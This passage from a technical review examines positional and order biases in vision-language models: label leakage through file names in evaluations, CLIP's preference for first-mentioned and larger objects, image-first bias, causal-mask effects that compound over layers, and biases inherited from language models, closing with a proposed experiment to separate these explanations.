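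### Neutral names, random order and explicit warnings

The simplest precaution is to remove labels from file names and folders. Santos, Queiroz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalist Vision-Language Models for Fast Radio Burst detection*, where models had to distinguish images of simulated fast radio bursts (very short radio signals, mostly from other galaxies) from interference and noise. The team put all the images in one neutral folder and gave them names such as "sample_000000.png". Only the evaluation program used the separate file that linked these names to the correct answers. The images had no titles that could give away the class. The team also varied the background noise in every class so that overall brightness would not identify the bursts.

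Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, reached 94.05% accuracy under these conditions, so it did not need informative names to do well. The study did not test informative names. A direct test would show a model the same image under a neutral name, a correctly labeled name and a wrongly labeled name in the prompt. If naming an image of pure noise "burst_001.png" made the model report a burst, this would show that it relied on the name, much as adding "large" to a lesion's caption showed that a model relied on the caption.

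Neutral file names can still reveal the class if the files are numbered in the order of a sorted dataset. For example, if the first 1,000 files are bursts and the next 1,000 are not, the number alone identifies the class. Developers should therefore shuffle the images before numbering them.

When the task is to sort several images, the program should also shuffle them within each prompt and map the answer back to the original files. A random shuffle leaves $n$ images in the right order with probability $1/n!$, which is one half for two images, one sixth for three and about 4% for four. A model that always repeats the supplied order would still score 50% on pairs. Reporting the score from repetition alone, as Li and colleagues did, shows readers this baseline. For video, the program should instead check that the frames load in time order.

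Another precaution is to tell the model that the labels carry no information. *RoboReason* (Anupam, Lal and colleagues, 2026) gave models shuffled frames of a robot carrying out a task. The prompt described the task, asked for the chronological order and stated that the frame numbers did not reflect it. GPT-5 ordered two frames correctly 64% to 68% of the time, depending on how much it reasoned. It scored 47% to 49% with three frames and 16% to 20% with five, where guessing would score less than 1%.

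Anupam and colleagues did not run the same test without the warning, so its effect is unknown. A similar instruction hardly helped in Vo and colleagues' counting tests. A warning is easy to add, but it cannot replace random order, because a model may not follow it.

Training on shuffled frames had a much clearer effect. Qwen3-VL-8B ordered three robot frames correctly 18.0% of the time, close to what it would score by guessing or by always repeating the labels. Supervised training on about 8,800 shuffled examples raised its accuracy to 50.7%, while reinforcement learning on the same kind of data raised it only to 22.7%.

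## How much order bias comes from pre-training

Vision-language models tend to favour the opening of a caption, an image placed before the question, and some images in a series over others. There are three main explanations for these biases, and they make different predictions:

- The training data favour certain positions. If important content usually comes first, a model can learn to rely on whatever comes first. The bias should then match the order in the data, grow during training and shrink when developers shuffle the data.
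- The network's design favours certain positions. The causal mask and the position encodings would then create a bias even in a model trained on perfectly balanced data, and models with the same design should share it.
- The bias comes from the language model. Most multimodal language models start from a model that has already learned from text, and they may keep its habits. Both models should then favour the same positions when they read the same text.

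All three can be partly true. An inherited bias, for example, must have come from the language model's own data or design.

### First-mentioned and larger objects in CLIP

The most detailed evidence on training data comes from dual encoders. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 190,000 computer-rendered images, each showing two to five of 72 everyday objects. The captions only list the objects, as in "pizza and apple and desk". To find which object dominates a caption's vector, the team compared that vector with the vectors of single-object captions and recorded the closest match. For four-object captions, an unbiased encoder would match the object in each position 25% of the time.

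| Text encoder | Causal mask | First object | Fourth object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on DataComp | Yes | 71.1% | 3.9% |
| CLIP trained on LAION | Yes | 64.0% | 3.8% |
| SigLIP | No | 58.1% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | Yes | 50.3% | 6.8% |
| CLIP with an XLM-RoBERTa text encoder | No | 44.0% | 14.2% |
| Sentence-BERT (text only) | No | 29.0% | 33.6% |
| SimCSE (text only) | No | 27.6% | 34.8% |

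Every encoder trained to match images favoured the first object, while the two trained only on text slightly favoured the last. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from training with images and not from the attention mechanism. They base this on the XLM-RoBERTa model, which has no causal mask. SigLIP is stronger support, because it also has no causal mask and favoured the first object more than OpenAI's CLIP did. The XLM-RoBERTa figure is also uncertain, because a shorter companion paper, *Analyzing CLIP’s Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025), gives 34.0% for what appears to be the same test.

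The image encoders were biased toward large objects. When one of four objects was bigger than the rest, the closest single-object picture showed that object 60% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On real photographs from MS-COCO, the figure was 37% to 44%.

Abbasi and colleagues propose that the two biases are connected. A large object covers more image patches, so it has more influence on the image's vector. If captions also tend to name the largest object first, training the model to match captions to images will teach the text encoder to give more weight to the object named first. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) similarly suggests that training on web captions biases CLIP's image encoder toward the most prominent object.

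A language model listed the objects in each caption from 200,000 LAION image-caption pairs, and a segmentation program measured their areas in the image. The largest object usually came early in the caption. The same pattern held in MS-COCO captions with two to five objects.

They also tested a CLIP model at five points in its training, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 billion examples. The share of captions matched to their first object rose steadily. This is consistent with the model learning the bias from its data, but training could also strengthen a tendency created by the network's design. In another test, captions began with either a large object, such as a castle, or a small one, such as a key, followed by three medium-sized objects. The first object dominated more often when it was large. Size therefore seems to affect the text encoder even without a picture, though large objects may simply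 be more common as the main subject of a photograph.

The preference for the first object is not universal. Abbasi and colleagues report similar results for longer captions, but some of their figures differ. When a long caption named three simple shapes, the larger version of OpenAI's CLIP matched the first shape 24% of the time, the second 40% and the third 36%.

Where the bias exists, it can cause serious errors. In one test, a model had to choose between a true caption and one that named an absent object. OpenAI's CLIP had 99.6% accuracy when the true caption began with the largest object and the false one began with the absent object. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when the true caption put the largest object last and the false caption put it first. On MS-COCO, the same change lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 26.4%, so the model usually chose the false caption. Part of that drop may come from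 awkward wording, since the reordered captions included sentences such as "Looking out the side of a car door window is an adorable dog."

### Where images stand in web documents

The equivalent statistic for multimodal language models would be how often an image comes before the text about it. Gan and colleagues attribute image-first bias largely to training data dominated by image-first sequences, but they do not count those sequences.

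The best-known public collections of web pages with images do not settle the matter:

- *OBELICS* (2023) contains 141 million pages with 353 million images and keeps the original order of text and images. The median page has one image and 677 tokens of text.
- Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal C4*, collected 101 million pages with 571 million images. The median page has two images and 13 sentences. A program ignored where the images originally stood and assigned them to sentences by CLIP similarity. During training, an image can go before or after its sentence.

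These counts do not measure how often an image precedes the text that describes it. In Multimodal C4, the developers partly determined this order, so a model trained on that dataset would not learn the natural order of web pages.

Even an equal mix of image-first and text-first pages might not remove the bias. Because of the causal mask, an image can help a model predict only the text that follows it. If a page describes a photograph and then shows it, the model gets no practice in using the photograph to predict that description. A prompt with the image last requires the model to read a question, then an image, and then answer the question. Ordinary web pages rarely have this structure.

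Gan and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL still favours images at the start even though its training included interleaved text and images, and that further fine-tuning on such data did not reliably help. These findings are weak evidence against the data explanation because neither shows what would happen if half of all training questions came before their images.

An older experiment in *Flamingo* (2022) came closer to varying the order directly. The model can draw on just one image for each piece of text, and on a web page the right image is often unclear. If "This is my cat!" appears between a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, the text belongs to the picture after it, but on another page the text might belong to the picture before it. *Flamingo* compared always using the previous image, always using the next one, and choosing between the two at random for each page. Random choice worked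 slightly better than either fixed rule. *OpenFlamingo* (2023), an open reproduction, always uses the previous image.

The Flamingo test measured general performance, not sensitivity to order, and its evaluation prompts put the image first. It still suggests that developers can vary the order during training without making the model worse.

### How a causal mask compounds over layers

A causal mask can favour early tokens even if the data do not. Suppose a network processes three tokens, and in each layer every token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The first token attends only to itself, the second to the first two, and the third to all three.

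After one layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. In the next layer, it again takes a third from each token, but the second token now contains half of the first, and the third already contains a third of it. The first token's share of the third is therefore

$$\frac13\cdot1+\frac13\cdot\frac12+\frac13\cdot\frac13=\frac{11}{18}\approx61\%$$

The table shows what the third token contains as the number of layers grows.

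| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The first token comes to dominate even though no single layer is biased toward it. This happens because its information reaches the third token both directly and through the second, and the number of such routes grows with every layer.

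Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this result. Let $P^{(t)}(i,j)$ be the share of token $i$ that comes from token $j$ at depth $t$. For every token after the first,

$$P^{(t)}(i,j)\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so the first token's share approaches 100%. The proof works because softmax, the function that produces attention weights, never makes a permitted weight exactly zero.

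But the constant $\varepsilon$ can be very small, since a trained network may give most tokens almost no attention. If it were 0.0001, the factor for the second token at a depth of 40 would still be 0.996, which hardly limits its share. The theory also leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's old content forward. If every layer in the three-token example kept half of the old content, the first token's share after ten layers would be 90.5% instead of 99.8%. The direction of the effect is the same, but its size in a real model depends on what the model has learned.

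Position encodings often pull the other way. Some reduce attention as the distance between tokens grows, for example by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for each step, where $m$ sets the strength of the reduction. Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token $x$ places back is then roughly proportional to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-xm}$$

The first part counts the routes between the two tokens and grows with distance, while the second shrinks with distance. Their product is greatest at a distance of about $x=t/(e^m-1)$, where $t$ is the depth, so the most influential token is further back in deeper networks. With $m=0.5$, it is about 15 places back at a depth of 10 and about 31 places back at a depth of 20. Rotary encoding has a similar but weaker effect.

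The team tested the theory on small attention networks, where they could control the data completely. Each input was a list of eight labelled items followed by a query that matched at least one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. In one experiment, the match was equally likely to be at any position during training. They then put identical items at two positions and compared accuracy when one or the other counted as correct. The networks were more accurate when the earlier one did, and adding layers strengthened this bias with every position encoding tested. Since the training data were balanced, the bias must have come from the networks' design.

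In another experiment, the match was always first or last during training. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle, with or without a causal mask. A network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned only the preference for the start. The dip in the middle did not appear with balanced data or with the other biased data tested. This suggests that the mask alone favours the beginning, while a preference for both ends also requires suitable training data.

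These networks processed no images and had only a few layers, so the results show what is possible but not how large the effect is in Qwen3-VL. The first token in a real prompt is often a formatting marker, and a preference for it need not lead to a preference for the first photograph. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also treats the causal mask as a source of bias, and *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes how to fix the resulting problems in practice as an open question.

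Wu and colleagues prove that when all the tokens in an opening block can attend to one another, later tokens come to depend on the block as a whole, and each token in the block keeps some influence. In models such as Molmo2, which let image tokens attend to later image tokens, an image at the start of the prompt would form such a block. This could favour image-first prompts even without a bias in the data, but nobody appears to have tested this by changing only the attention mask during training.

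### Biases inherited from a language model

When developers train only a projector and leave the language model unchanged, as Lee and colleagues did with GLM-5.2, the model handles text-only prompts exactly as it did before, so it must keep any preference for certain answer options in those prompts. That preference may or may not also affect questions with images. The original language model could not receive images, so no direct comparison is possible.

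Developers usually train the language model further, which could weaken or replace the biases it learned in pre-training. The clearest comparison comes from models that process sound instead of images. *Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six audio-language models on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct answer to each of the four option positions in turn and shuffling the others. Accuracy changed by about 5% for the steadiest models and by up to 24% for Phi-4-Multimodal, which favoured option A and avoided D.

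They then compared two of the models with their text-only counterparts on written exam questions:

- Voxtral-Small-24B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B had broadly similar biases, which suggests that Voxtral had inherited its bias.
- Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had clearly different biases, so later training had probably changed them.

Two pairs are too few to show which outcome is more common. The comparison also covers only answer options in written questions, and a model's bias can depend on the kind of input. Voxtral-Mini-3B tended to under-select option D when the questions were written but over-selected it when they were spoken. A model's bias on text may therefore be a poor predictor of its bias on images.

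These biases also differ between models, which is evidence against a purely architectural explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash generally preferred D, both Qwen models leaned towards A, and Voxtral-Small disfavoured A. A causal mask that always favoured early content would not produce all three patterns.

Image generators may also inherit order bias from CLIP. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to read its prompts. Abbasi and colleagues gave three versions of it 1,000 prompts that each named four objects, then used an object detector to check which ones appeared in the pictures. With version 1.4, the first object appeared in 57.7% of pictures and the fourth in 35.4%. With the newer SD-XL, the figures were 79.2% and 64.0%. These results are consistent with an inherited bias, although the rest of the generator could contribute too.

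There is little comparable evidence for multimodal language models. The test of the Arabic-tuned model AIN, for instance, did not include the model its developers started from. A better study would give the same written questions, with the options in every order, to a language model and to the vision-language model built from it. Testing at several points during visual training would show whether an old bias faded or a new one appeared.

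### Comparing the explanations

The evidence for learned bias is strongest for captions, since even encoders without a causal mask favour early words. Lavoie and colleagues also found that attention declines steadily from the start of the caption to the end in Long-CLIP, while it stays about even in DeBias-CLIP, which has the same design but was trained on captions prepared differently. Although this comparison concerns fine-tuning, it shows that the design does not force attention to decline. In Wu and Albreiki's test, shuffling captions during fine-tuning removed only about a third of the positional effect, but the rest may be left over from CLIP's original training.

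When a model is given several images, the mask affects order bias but cannot explain why different models favour different positions. One possible explanation, based on Wu and colleagues' work with small networks, is that the mask gives early tokens an advantage, and training can add a preference for other positions if the position encodings let the network identify them.

Image-first bias is the hardest to explain with current evidence. Training data, the mask and the standard prompt format could all favour the same order, and researchers have mostly studied finished models in which all three are present. The missing experiment is to pre-train the same network on the same images and text three times, changing only the order. Every question would follow its image in one run and precede it in another, and the order would be random in the third. Each model would then be tested with both orders.

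| Order during training | Better test order if only the data matter | Better test order if only the design matters |
|---|---|---|
| Image always first | Image first | Image first |
| Image always last | Image last | Image first |
| Random | No difference | Image first |

The run with the image always first is the closest to how developers train most current models, but only the other two runs can distinguish between the explanations. If the model trained on random order still did better with the image first, that gap would be a direct estimate of how much of the bias does not come from the order of the visual training data.

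The researchers could test whether the gap comes from the design or is inherited from pre-training by repeating all three runs with a language model that starts from random weights. A gap that appeared only with the pre-trained language model would suggest it was inherited, while a gap in both cases would suggest it came from the design. The models could be small, since the aim is to compare them with one another, not to reach high scores.
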